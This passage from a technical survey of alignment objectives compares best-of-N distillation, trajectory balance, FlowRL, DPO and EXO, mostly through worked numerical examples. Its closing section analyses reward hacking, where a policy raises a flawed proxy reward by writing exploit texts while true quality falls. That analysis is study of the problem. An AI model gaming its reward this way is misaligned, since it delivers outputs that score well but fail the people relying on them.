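| 4 | 0.002, 0.05, 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Limit | 0, 0, 1 | 2.30 |

As the number of rounds grows, the target approaches the single text that unpenalized reward maximization would choose. Reporting β without the number of rounds does not specify the target.

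### The best-of-N distribution

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, also defines a target that a model can learn. The winner scores no higher than x exactly when all N candidates score no higher than x. Let F(x) be the share of the base model's texts that score no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the share that score strictly lower. If no two texts tie, the probability that x wins is

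F(x)ᴺ − F⁻(x)ᴺ

When every text is individually improbable, the probability of selecting x as the best of N samples is close to N a(x) F(x)ᴺ⁻¹. With N = 8, the best text becomes about 8 times as probable as before, and a text of median quality becomes about one-sixteenth as probable. No text can become more than N times as probable, so the KL divergence from the base model is at most log N.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best-of-N distribution is a reward-tilted distribution, with β = 1/(N − 1) and a reward of log F(x) plus a small correction. The reward depends only on how a text ranks among the base model's texts, so stretching the scale of the original scores does not change it. It also penalizes bad texts much more than it favors good ones. A text at the 1st percentile gets −4.6, a median text −0.69 and the best text 0.

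Best-of-N is often close to the distribution tilted by the original reward, but rarely equal to it. In the three-text example, best-of-4 gives the texts probabilities of 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34, with an average reward of 1.21. The reward-tilted distribution at the same KL from the base model (0.52) gives them probabilities of 0.19, 0.36 and 0.45, with an average reward of 1.26.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by the length of the text, goes to zero as texts get longer. The proof assumes that each step depends only on a limited context and that the reward is a sum of local terms, which excludes a test of whether the final answer is correct. The total divergence may still grow, and N has to increase exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token text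 requires N ≈ 22,000. For single outputs whose rewards never tie, the paper finds that the two distributions are identical only if the rewards follow one particular exponential shape.

That last result does not apply to a verifier, because a verifier gives different texts the same reward. If best-of-N breaks ties at random, correct texts keep their relative probabilities from the base model, and so do incorrect texts. The output distribution is therefore exactly a reward-tilted distribution. With a base success rate of 10%, best-of-8 succeeds 57% of the time, which corresponds to β ≈ 0.40.

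### Distilling best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling generates N samples for every answer. Best-of-N distillation (BOND), introduced by Sessa and colleagues, trains a policy to match the best-of-N distribution while generating only one sample per answer.

Both directions of KL are practical here. For forward KL, the developer trains on the best of N sampled texts, as in rejection sampling fine-tuning. For reverse KL, the developer uses a policy gradient with each text's estimated rank as the reward. Sessa and colleagues expected forward KL alone to spread the policy too widely and reverse KL alone to make it collapse, so they minimize a weighted average of the two, known as the Jeffreys divergence. In their tests on news summaries with N = 8, weighting the two equally reduced both divergences and raised the summaries' ranks about as much as reverse KL alone, while forward KL alone raised them less.

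Training with a large N takes a lot of compute and magnifies errors in the estimated ranks, because the formula raises those ranks to the power N − 1. But applying best-of-N to a best-of-N distribution gives best-of-N², so ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024 if each round fits its target. In the summarization tests, single-round training with N of 4, 8 or 16 stopped improving, while repeated rounds with N of 2 or 4 kept raising the reward.

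The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three samples per prompt: one from the policy and two from an anchor model, which is a moving average of past policies. The forward-KL update trains the policy on the better anchor sample. For the reverse-KL update, the policy's sample gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor samples, and 0 otherwise. A median text scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log(16)/4 = log 0.5, which is the log of its quantile.

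On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND reached higher rewards at a given KL than KL-penalized REINFORCE did at any of four penalty strengths. Google also used J-BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 models. Sessa and colleagues consider it an advantage that developers don't have to choose a penalty strength in advance. The drawback is that J-BOND has no fixed target. Its anchor follows the policy, so the implied N keeps growing until training stops.

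### The trajectory balance loss

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) build an object step by step and aim to produce each object with probability proportional to a given score. An early use was proposing varied candidate molecules. Many sequences of steps can lead to the same molecule, which complicates the calculation, but a language model writes each text in only one order. For text, the trajectory balance loss is therefore simply

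L(x) = ( log Z + log π(x) − log P(x) )²

Training either adjusts log Z along with the policy or estimates log Z from a batch as the average of log P(x) − log π(x). If the loss is zero for every text, π(x) = P(x)/Z, so the policy matches the target. The score P(x) must be positive, because a text with P(x) = 0 has an infinite loss. A developer with a yes-or-no test therefore uses a softer score, such as a(x) exp(b(x)/β).

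The gradient for one text, with log Z held fixed, is 2 (log Z + log π(x) − log P(x)) ∇ log π(x). When the texts come from the policy, log Z acts as a baseline and drops out of the average, which leaves

2 E[ log(π(x)/p(x)) ∇ log π(x) ] = 2 ∇KL(π || p)

A policy trained with trajectory balance on its own samples takes the same average step as one trained by KL-penalized reinforcement learning toward the same target. This follows from a result that Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues prove in *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) for GFlowNets in general. The variance of those steps can differ. *Trajectory balance* (2022), which introduced the loss, derives a lower variance near the optimum than plain REINFORCE has.

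### Samples from outside the policy

The equivalence with reverse KL ends when the texts come from a source other than the current policy, such as a replay buffer of texts from earlier in training. Any source that covers the whole target leaves the ideal solution unchanged, because zero loss on every text still means a perfect match. If the policy cannot match the target, the source determines which errors matter most. Whitammer and colleagues describe choosing a source as choosing how to weight each text's loss.

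In the earlier example, half of the target's texts are in French, but a batch sampled from the policy almost never contains a French text. The English texts all have the same log ratio, so adjusting log Z brings the batch's loss to zero and the policy learns nothing. If half of each batch instead comes from a buffer of French texts, each of those texts has a log ratio of −13.1 at the correct Z. Training then raises each one's probability with a gradient weight proportional to 13.1, whereas DPG would use a weight of 500,000.

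An unbiased estimate of the reverse-KL gradient from the same French texts would need importance weights of π(x) divided by the buffer's probability, which would give those texts almost no influence. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) notes that such weights also tend to have high variance, a problem trajectory balance avoids by not using them. With samples from the target p, trajectory balance minimizes the average squared log ratio over p. Like forward KL, this average grows without limit as the policy's probability on part of the target approaches zero. Training on the French texts still requires finding them first.

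### Amortizing intractable inference

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses GFlowNet training to sample hidden text, such as the reasoning between a question and its answer. The target weights each piece of reasoning by the base model's joint probability of the question, reasoning and answer. "Amortizing" means doing the search for such reasoning once, during training, so that later samples need only ordinary generation.

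The loss, a variant of trajectory balance, compares every pair of positions in a text and treats each position as a possible end. The training texts came from the policy, a version of it made either more or less random, and a replay buffer. The models had up to 6 billion parameters.

In a first demonstration, GPT-J had to generate random integers between 0 and 100. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001. PPO taught the model to write valid numbers but left their distribution badly skewed, because all valid numbers earned the same reward.

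For sentence continuation, the target distribution was GPT-2 XL's probabilities raised to a power above one, which favors likely sentences. The trained policy found sentences with higher likelihood than diverse beam search did, which searches for several different high-probability outputs. With five times the computation, beam search did about as well on likelihood but produced less varied sentences.

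Another task was to write the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the completed stories at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning, 2.4 for prompting and 4.3 for the original sentences.

Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-J to give a reason before classifying a movie review as objective or subjective, and took a majority vote over ten reasons. With 20 labeled reviews, this method reached 81.1% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning was slightly ahead with 50 reviews, at 89.7% against 87.7%.

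The largest differences came from addition and subtraction problems, where the model could use a calculator for two numbers at a time. Training covered problems with three or four numbers:

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet, 50 worked solutions in the buffer | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
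| GFlowNet, no worked solutions | 22.6% | 5.8% | 3.4% |

Hu and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to a flawed reward. PPO produced texts that scored well but never called the calculator. They argue that matching the whole distribution avoids collapse onto one such mode, but their examples don't fit this explanation. For 1 − 9 + 8, PPO's invalid text had a log score of −13.17 and the GFlowNet's correct steps had −27.75, so a policy that matched this target would write the invalid text about two million times as often as the correct one. The invalid text also scores higher in the other two examples they list.

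The worked solutions explain the result better, because without them the GFlowNet did worse than PPO. They kept the policy near correct reasoning that scored low. The experiment is good evidence that outside samples help, but it does not show that matching the target works better than maximizing the score.

### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied trajectory balance to long reasoning. They start from a target proportional to a(x) exp(15 r(x)), where r is the reward after the same normalization as in GRPO. A small network predicts log Z from the prompt. They make two changes to the loss:

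1. They divide log π(x) and log a(x) by the number of tokens, because the gradients of answers with thousands of tokens were otherwise too large.
2. They multiply each answer's loss by a clipped importance weight, because part of each batch comes from a slightly older policy.

The first change alters the target. If |x| is the number of tokens, the loss is now zero when

log( π(x)/a(x) ) = |x| ( 15 r(x) − log Z )

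When the policy solves a problem half the time, the normalized rewards of correct and incorrect answers differ by 2. Even without the length factor, this difference favors correct answers by a factor of exp(30), or about 10¹³, so the target contains almost no incorrect ones. The length factor also changes the proportions among correct answers. If the base model solves a problem half the time, and its correct answers are equally likely to have 500 or 1,000 tokens, the new target makes the long ones 1.56 times as probable as the short ones, while the original target would have kept them equally probable.

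Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on programming. The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem:

| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 23.0% | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| Mathematics, 32B | 22.7% | 43.3% | 38.3% | 48.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, average | 30.7% | 35.1% | 32.8% | 37.4% |
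| LiveCodeBench, at least one of 16 correct | 49.5% | 54.5% | 52.3% | 56.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.9% | 82.3% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 887 | 1,403 | 1,314 | 1,549 |

The paper's headline gains of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO are in percentage points and apply to the 32B model. For the 7B model, the gains are 3.2 and 3.7 points. On AMC 2023, the 7B model scored lower with FlowRL (54.5%) than with GRPO (64.5%). GRPO may have been a weak baseline at 32B, since the model scored 8 points lower on the Minerva benchmark after GRPO training than before it.

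GPT-4o-mini rated how diverse each method's solutions to competition problems were, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, FlowRL beat PPO by 2.3 points in average accuracy but by only 1.8 points in coverage, the chance that at least one of 16 programs was correct.

*Beyond Mode Collapse*, which proposes a competing method, argues that FlowRL is still prone to mode-seeking because it minimizes reverse KL. Zhu and colleagues write that they use reverse KL because they can sample only from the policy. FlowRL's importance weights strengthen the objection because they reweight older samples to approximate an average over the current policy, which gives up most of the freedom that samples from outside that policy offer. In practice, though, removing the weights lowered the 7B model's average math score from 35.6% to 26.7%.

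FlowRL's reported gains can't come from the direction of the divergence, because FlowRL minimizes reverse KL, as KL-penalized reinforcement learning does. They could come from the target, the length normalization or the learned baseline. Comparing FlowRL with KL-penalized reinforcement learning toward the same target would separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

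### Replay and asynchronous training

According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning for language models is still almost entirely on-policy, partly because off-policy methods are often unstable. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) had made fuller use of off-policy samples a few months before FlowRL. In its system, several processors keep generating answers with slightly outdated copies of the policy and add them to a shared buffer, while another processor trains on the buffer without waiting for new answers.

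The main benefit was speed. On grade-school mathematics, training was nearly 50 times as fast as with VinePPO, the only baseline with similar accuracy. On summarization, training was about 5 times as fast as with an asynchronous baseline on the same hardware, and the quality matched PPO's.

The evidence on diversity is mixed. When the task was to write varied prompts that provoke toxic replies from GPT-2, the average distance between prompts was 0.65 for an ordinary GFlowNet on one processor, compared with 0.42 for the asynchronous system on four processors and 0.49 on 64. With Llama models, the asynchronous system's prompts were slightly more varied. Relying more on old samples lowered the win rate on summarization, from 0.82 when half of the sampling favored recent texts to 0.67 when 40% did. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that training on older samples works well as long as recent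 ones are included.

Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, replace the square with other functions of the log ratio Δ = log π(x) − log p(x). Each function matches the gradient of a chosen f-divergence on the policy's own samples and keeps the same ideal solution on outside samples. For forward KL, their formula gives

L(x) = exp(−Δ) − 1 + Δ

This is the K3 estimator with the target in place of the base model, which is consistent with the earlier finding that K3 in the loss gives a forward-KL gradient. In the French example, the losses push on each sampled text as follows:

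| Divergence | Upward push on a French text | Downward push on an English text |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (half the squared log ratio) | 13.1 | 0.69 |
| α = 0.5 | 1,412 | 0.59 |
| Forward KL | 499,999 | 0.50 |

The forward-KL version brings back the strong pressure toward coverage, but also the very large weights that make DPG noisy. Fawkes and Hartford found that mass-covering versions led to policies with higher entropy, including in asynchronous training of language models.

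They also report that the developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2, two large language models, trained with a version of the squared loss that used the policy that had generated the current samples as its reference model, instead of the original base model. If every round reached its target, k rounds would give a(x) exp(k r(x)/β), the same sharpening as repeated exponential weighting.

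## Direct preference optimization and exact optimization

When the data consists of labelers' choices between two answers, KL-penalized reinforcement learning first fits a reward model to these comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Some researchers argue that DPO minimizes a forward KL and that this is its flaw.

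### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the reward-tilted distribution, p(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β log( p(x)/a(x) ) + β log Z

This looks useless, because Z is intractable. But the standard preference model, the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference r(y) − r(y′). Zeng and colleagues derive the model from a labeler who perceives each reward with independent random noise of a particular shape, and picks the answer that seems better. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels:

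Pr(y beats y′) = σ( β log(p(y)/a(y)) − β log(p(y′)/a(y′)) )

DPO puts the policy π in place of p and maximizes the likelihood of the recorded choices. For a winner w and a loser l, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log(π(w)/a(w)) − β log(π(l)/a(l)) )

The quantity β log(π(x)/a(x)) acts as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a reward of this form can represent any set of Bradley–Terry preferences. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the target distribution.

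A DPO gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted by β times the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong preference. This weight is 0.5β at the start of training and falls to 0.05β once the implicit rewards assign 95% probability to the correct preference. Without the weight, the model could degenerate. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as good as PPO.

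### In what sense the loss is a forward KL

Suppose that a share ω of labelers prefers y to y′, while the policy implies a share of q. Averaged over labelers, the loss is

−ω log q − (1 − ω) log(1 − q) = KL(ω || q) + the entropy of the labels

where KL(ω || q) compares two distributions with two outcomes each. Only the KL term depends on the policy, so DPO minimizes a forward KL from the labels to the policy's implied preferences. If 80% of labelers prefer y, an untrained policy has a loss of 0.69. The minimum is 0.50, and the difference of 0.19 is the KL.

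Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this for Bradley–Terry fitting in general, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data, so pairs that nobody compared have no weight. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, obtain the same result for DPO, although they call the divergence "reverse".

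The Bradley–Terry model can fit poorly even on the pairs that labelers compared. Suppose they prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. DPO then keeps the base model's proportions among them, as if the labelers had no preferences.

A forward KL over pairs of labels is much narrower than KL(p || π) over whole texts. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, connect the two by extending DPO to K answers sampled from the base model. A reward model gives each answer a target share, and the policy implies another:

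pᵢ = exp(r(xᵢ)/β) / Σⱼ exp(r(xⱼ)/β)

qᵢ = ( π(xᵢ)/a(xᵢ) ) / Σⱼ ( π(xⱼ)/a(xⱼ) )

The extended loss is −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, and its gradient approaches that of KL(p || π) as K goes to infinity. This is importance sampling with the base model as the proposal. By the earlier sample-size result, K must be around exp(KL(p || a)) for a reasonable approximation, but human comparisons have K = 2.

Ordinary DPO also places β differently, leaving the reward undivided and raising π(x)/a(x) to the power β. In the limit, it therefore fits a softened policy, proportional to π(x)^β a(x)^(1−β), to a target proportional to a(x) exp(r(x)). A perfect fit still gives π = p. But with β = 0.1, making an answer 1,000 times less likely under π only halves its weight in the softened policy, so the loss penalizes π for missing answers much less than KL(p || π) would.

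### The argument for reverse KL

Ji and colleagues argue for a different loss in five steps:

1. KL-penalized reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π || p).
2. DPO, in its extended form, minimizes the forward KL, KL(p || π).
3. A policy that writes one token at a time cannot represent every target p.
4. When the policy cannot fit the target, forward KL spreads it over and between the modes, while reverse KL concentrates it on a main mode.
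5. Answers from a main mode are better than a spread that includes poor answers.

The alleged defect here is mass covering, the property for which other researchers choose forward KL. The first premise is a theorem, but the second holds only in the limit of many samples. The third rests on worst-case results from Lin and colleagues. The fourth rests on pictures of a single bell curve, though Dymetman's three-token experiment also supports it.

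The last premise is a judgment about what a model is for. Ji and colleagues hold that diversity is worth having only among good answers. That is reasonable for a user who wants one helpful reply, but it does not suit a developer who wants half of all biographies to be about women.

Their method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), uses the same shares in the opposite order:

L = Σᵢ qᵢ log( qᵢ/pᵢ )

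With unlimited samples, the gradient of exact optimization points in the same direction as that of the KL-penalized objective. A human comparison label gives the preferred response a probability of 1 and the other 0, which would make the reverse KL infinite. Ji and colleagues therefore use 1 − ε and ε, for a small ε.

With only two answers, there is little room for mode seeking. If the DPO labels are smoothed in the same way, both losses reach their minimum when the policy favors the winner with probability 1 − ε. They differ in how hard they push toward that point. With ε = 0.01, the slopes with respect to the difference in implicit reward are:

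| Policy's implied probability that the winner wins | DPO with smoothed labels | EXO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 |

EXO's gradient is largest on pairs whose two responses the policy ranks about equally, and close to zero on pairs that the policy ranks strongly against the label. The small gradient helps if those labels are mistakes and slows learning if they are correct.

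### Reported results

Ji and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on summarization and dialogue, and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the base model and with the answers that labelers had chosen. The win rates were:

| Method | Summaries, against base | Summaries, against chosen | Dialogue, against base | Dialogue, against chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, comparisons only | 57.0% | 30.5% | 58.0% | 37.0% |
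| EXO, comparisons only | 83.0% | 55.0% | 73.0% | 51.0% |
| DPO, reward model | 70.0% | 41.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |
| EXO, reward model | 88.5% | 64.0% | 83.5% | 60.0% |
| PPO | 77.0% | 52.0% | 66.5% | 52.0% |
| Best of 128 | 83.5% | 60.0% | 86.0% | 63.0% |

On instruction following with a 6-billion-parameter model, EXO beat its closest competitor by 10% according to GPT-4 and by 5% according to human judges.

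In the first two rows, EXO and DPO differ in more than the direction of the KL, because only EXO smoothed the labels. The rows with a reward model are a cleaner test because both methods had the same target shares, and EXO still won by 8 to 23 percentage points. A sentiment task gives more direct evidence. Increasing K from 4 to 8, which brings extended DPO closer to a true forward KL, worsened its trade-off between reward and divergence from the base model. EXO's trade-off stabilized as K grew. The win rates don't measure how varied the answers are, so they could show the benefit of reverse KL but not its drawback.

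Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, generalize both losses to f-divergences over the sampled answers. They swap the usual names, so their "reverse KL" is DPO and their "forward KL" is EXO. Their α also runs the opposite way from Kruszewski and colleagues', with EXO near 0 and DPO near 1. In their dialogue tests, an α of 0.1, close to EXO, worked best. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.3% with their method and 40.3% with DPO. But their method also uses the length-normalized score from another method, SimPO, which reached 44.7% by itself, so the divergence probably explains little of that gain. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) makes the same argument for image generators and replaces DPO's forward KL with a reverse KL.

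### Whether DPO covers the target

If DPO really minimized KL(p || π), it would protect every answer in the target. A case with three answers shows that it need not. Let the base probabilities be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and let β = 1. Labelers compare only the first two answers, and the first wins 80% of the time. Those two have equal base probabilities, so the loss is minimal whenever the first is four times as probable as the second, whatever happens to the third. The last column assumes that the third answer's true reward makes (0.64, 0.16, 0.20) the target:

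| Policy | DPO loss | KL(π \|\| a) | KL(p \|\| π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 (base model) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.64, 0.16, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.08, 0.02, 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 | infinite |

DPO cannot distinguish the last three policies, although one assigns almost no probability to either compared answer and another assigns none to the third answer. EXO reverses the divergence but cannot distinguish them either, because its loss on the same pair depends on the same ratio. In DPO, β sets the target size of that ratio but doesn't limit the policy's total distance from the base model.

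In *C-3DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) say this gap causes a known failure in which the winner's probability falls during training along with the loser's. In their example, the winner must end up 20 times as probable as the loser, which can happen whether both probabilities rise or both fall. (The falling pair they print, 0.001 and 0.0002, has a ratio of only 5.) They add a constraint, for instance that the product of the two probabilities stay constant. In the three-answer case, that constraint selects (0.80, 0.20, 0), which leaves the third answer with zero probability. Holding the sum constant instead selects (0.64, 0.16, 0.20).

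Where the lost probability goes depends on the network and the training. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that, in a simple model that ignores word order, DPO moves probability from the preferred answer to sequences containing only the tokens that most distinguish that answer from the rejected one. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that probability can move to outputs that were already likely before training and that no labeler preferred.

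More comparisons reduce the problem. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single optimum when every answer has some chance of being sampled for comparison. In the example, enough comparisons between the third answer and either of the others would determine its probability. But a real dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible texts, so most of the coverage has to come from the network's generalization. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer in the data that the base model can produce. This guarantee is weak because any positive probability satisfies it, whether 0.02 or 0.000002.

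*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) identifies DPO's regularizer, the part of the loss meant to keep the policy near the base model, as the cause. The usual regularizer is a simplified version of one that ties all unobserved answers to the same ratio π(x)/a(x). Computing the complete version requires a sum over every possible answer, so the paper approximates it.

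Misspecification can also cause DPO to lower the average reward. Gopalan and colleagues consider answers A, B and C with rewards 1, 2 and 0, a uniform base model, and a policy with one parameter θ that sets their probabilities in proportion to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. If only that pair counts and β = 1, DPO sets θ to 1, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The average reward falls from 1 to 0.85 because B, the best answer, is now unlikely. KL-penalized reinforcement learning would instead make θ negative. EXO would also set θ to 1 on this pair, because that value fits the labels exactly and makes both the forward and reverse KL divergences zero. The error comes from which answers labelers compared. Gopalan and colleagues add auxiliary variables to the loss so that the implicit rewards can fit the data without changing the policy to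 match.

### Preference learning as distribution estimation

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) drops the reward as a starting point and assumes that there is a target language model p whose probabilities directly determine preferences:

Pr(y beats y′) = p(y)^γ / ( p(y)^γ + p(y′)^γ )

where γ > 0 sets how strongly differences in probability affect the labels. The base model does not appear in this formula. If labelers are evenly split between two answers, and the base model writes one of them 100 times as often, DPO's target keeps the ratio of 100, whereas this target makes them equally probable. That is a strong assumption when answers differ in length, because long texts nearly always have much lower probabilities than short ones.

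The paper derives three objectives. The first maximizes the likelihood of the labels. The second, preference distillation, replaces the labels with a reward model's predicted probabilities. The third minimizes the reverse KL to a target estimated from the reward model, which amounts to KL-penalized reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. In practice, all three also include a KL penalty toward the base model.

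For all three, the forward KL from the target shrinks as 1/n in the number of comparisons n. The reverse-KL objective has the best of these guarantees, because only its reward model has to learn from the labeled answers. The proofs assume that the policy can represent the target and that the labeled answers cover the target well enough that errors on those answers bound errors elsewhere. The three-answer example violates the second assumption, so the guarantees do not apply to it.

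In summarization tests with Pythia-2.8B, the win rates against human-written summaries were:

| Approach | Standard method | Version from *Beyond RLHF* |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | DPO: 47.3% | Maximum likelihood: 49.1% |
| Reward model, supervised training | REBEL: 71.0% | Preference distillation: 73.8% |
| Reward model, reinforcement learning | PPO: 72.0% | Reverse KL: 73.0% |

Having a reward model mattered far more than the choice of objective. Preference distillation, which minimizes a forward KL between preference probabilities, did as well as the reverse-KL method, so it is harder to attribute DPO's weak results to the direction of its divergence.

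Other researchers estimate ratios between distributions. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) builds on direct imitation learning, which fits π(x)/a(x) to c(x)/a(x), where c is the distribution of the answers that labelers chose. The misfit is a Bregman divergence. For a convex function h, a true ratio R* and an estimate R, it is

h(R*) − h(R) − h′(R)(R* − R)

averaged over the base model's answers. With h(t) = t log t, this average is exactly KL(c || π), a forward KL. But c is a mild target. If both answers in each pair come from the base model, c can make no answer more than twice as probable as before, just as in best-of-2 sampling. The method also treats rejected answers as if they were ordinary samples from the base model, although labelers rejected them for being worse.

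*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) instead matches likelihood ratios within each labeled pair. According to *BSO* (2026), that paper shows that DPO belongs to the same family and estimates the ratio by logistic regression. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) also uses the logistic loss, mainly because it is simple.

These methods differ in what they match and where they measure the misfit:

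| Method | What the policy should match | Divergence | Measured over |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | labelers' choices | forward KL | compared pairs |
| EXO | shares set by labels or a reward model | reverse KL | K answers from the base model |
| f-PO | the same shares | any f-divergence | K answers from the base model |
| Maximum likelihood in *Beyond RLHF* | labelers' choices | forward KL | compared pairs |
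| Preference distillation | a reward model's predicted choices | forward KL | sampled pairs |
| Reverse KL in *Beyond RLHF* | a target estimated from a reward model | reverse KL | the policy's own answers |
| Direct imitation learning | the distribution of chosen answers | Bregman | the base model's answers |
| Ratio matching on pairs | likelihood ratios in the data | Bregman | compared pairs |

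## Distribution matching when the reward is wrong

A policy can write bad texts because it fits its target poorly (an approximation failure) or because the target itself gives bad texts high probability (a target failure). The collapse in Dymetman's bigram experiment is an approximation failure. Fitting the target more closely does not fix a target failure, because the policy then matches those high probabilities more accurately.

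When the target distribution is wrong, the reward is usually the cause. A learned reward is a proxy for the true (or "gold") reward, which represents what people want. In reward hacking, the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

If a text's true quality v(x) lies between 0 and 1, the policy's average quality splits into two parts, where the subscripts show which distribution the texts come from:

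E_π[v] = E_p[v] + ( E_π[v] − E_p[v] )

The size of the term in brackets is at most the total variation distance between policy and target, which Pinsker's inequality bounds by √(KL(p || π)/2). Lowering the forward KL therefore brings the policy's quality closer to the target's. It does not change the target's quality, E_p[v], which is fixed once the developer has chosen the base model, the reward and β.

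### One exploit in 10,000 texts

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the base model's texts exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 10, while all other texts score 0. Tilting multiplies the exploits' weight by exp(10/β). At β = 1, this factor is about 22,026, and their share of the target is

0.0001 × 22,026 / (0.0001 × 22,026 + 0.9999) ≈ 0.69

At β = 2, the factor is only 148 and the share is about 1.5%. A policy that fits the target faithfully by forward KL writes exploits at these rates. A limited policy trained on reverse KL may drop the exploits or write nothing else:

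| β | Exploits in the target | Reverse KL of a policy without exploits | Reverse KL of a policy with only exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.015 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 69% | 1.16 | 0.37 |

If the policy had to choose between these two options, reverse KL would be lower for the harmless one at β = 2 and for the disastrous one at β = 1. The two values are equal at β ≈ 1.09, where exploits make up half of the target. Forward KL is infinite for both policies.

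Poor sampling can hide the problem. A batch of 1,000 texts from the base model has a 90% chance of containing no exploits, so early training with either KL direction may never sample one. If it doesn't, the resulting policy is better than its target, and improving the approximation with larger batches or a better proposal distribution may lower quality.

### When a stronger tilt stops helping

Real reward models also carry useful information. Suppose now that 10% of the base model's texts are good and score 2, that exploits are as rare as before and still score 10, and that the remaining texts score 0. The target changes with β as follows:

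| β | Good texts | Exploits | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 0.01% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 23% | 1.3% | 0.6 |
| 1.3 | 29% | 14% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 19% | 57% | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 10.0 |

The share of good texts peaks when the average score reaches 2, which is the score of a good text. Tilting further raises the average mainly by increasing the share of exploits.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies this pattern for tilted distributions and best-of-N. It also proposes best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random. When scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the output of best-of-Poisson stays within 0.007 nats of a tilted distribution. Its true reward can still rise and then collapse, and such a small approximation error cannot explain the collapse.

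The true reward can change direction more than once as the tilt grows, so their theorem that it has at most one turning point is too general. If successive bands of proxy score have low, high, low and high true reward, and each band is much rarer than the last, a growing tilt moves the target distribution through all four, and the true reward rises, falls and rises again. The theorem holds in simpler cases, such as when the true reward rises with the proxy up to some score and is zero above it.

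Errors among the highest-scoring texts matter most because the tilt favors them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies that reverse the ranking of only the best or only the worst texts. When the proxy reverses the ranking of the best texts, performance can look acceptable at a small KL from the base model, but the win rate collapses as the KL grows. A proxy that ranks the best texts accurately is enough to guide training well.

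A developer can choose the tilt by scoring some outputs with both the proxy and the true reward, as Khalaf and colleagues do. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a few gold-scored outputs to calibrate the weights of a target that combines several models. Both methods improve the target itself but need some access to the true reward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* describes the quality of the reward model as an information-theoretic barrier, because no algorithm can reliably maximize a true reward that its proxy measures badly.

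### What an explicit target can add

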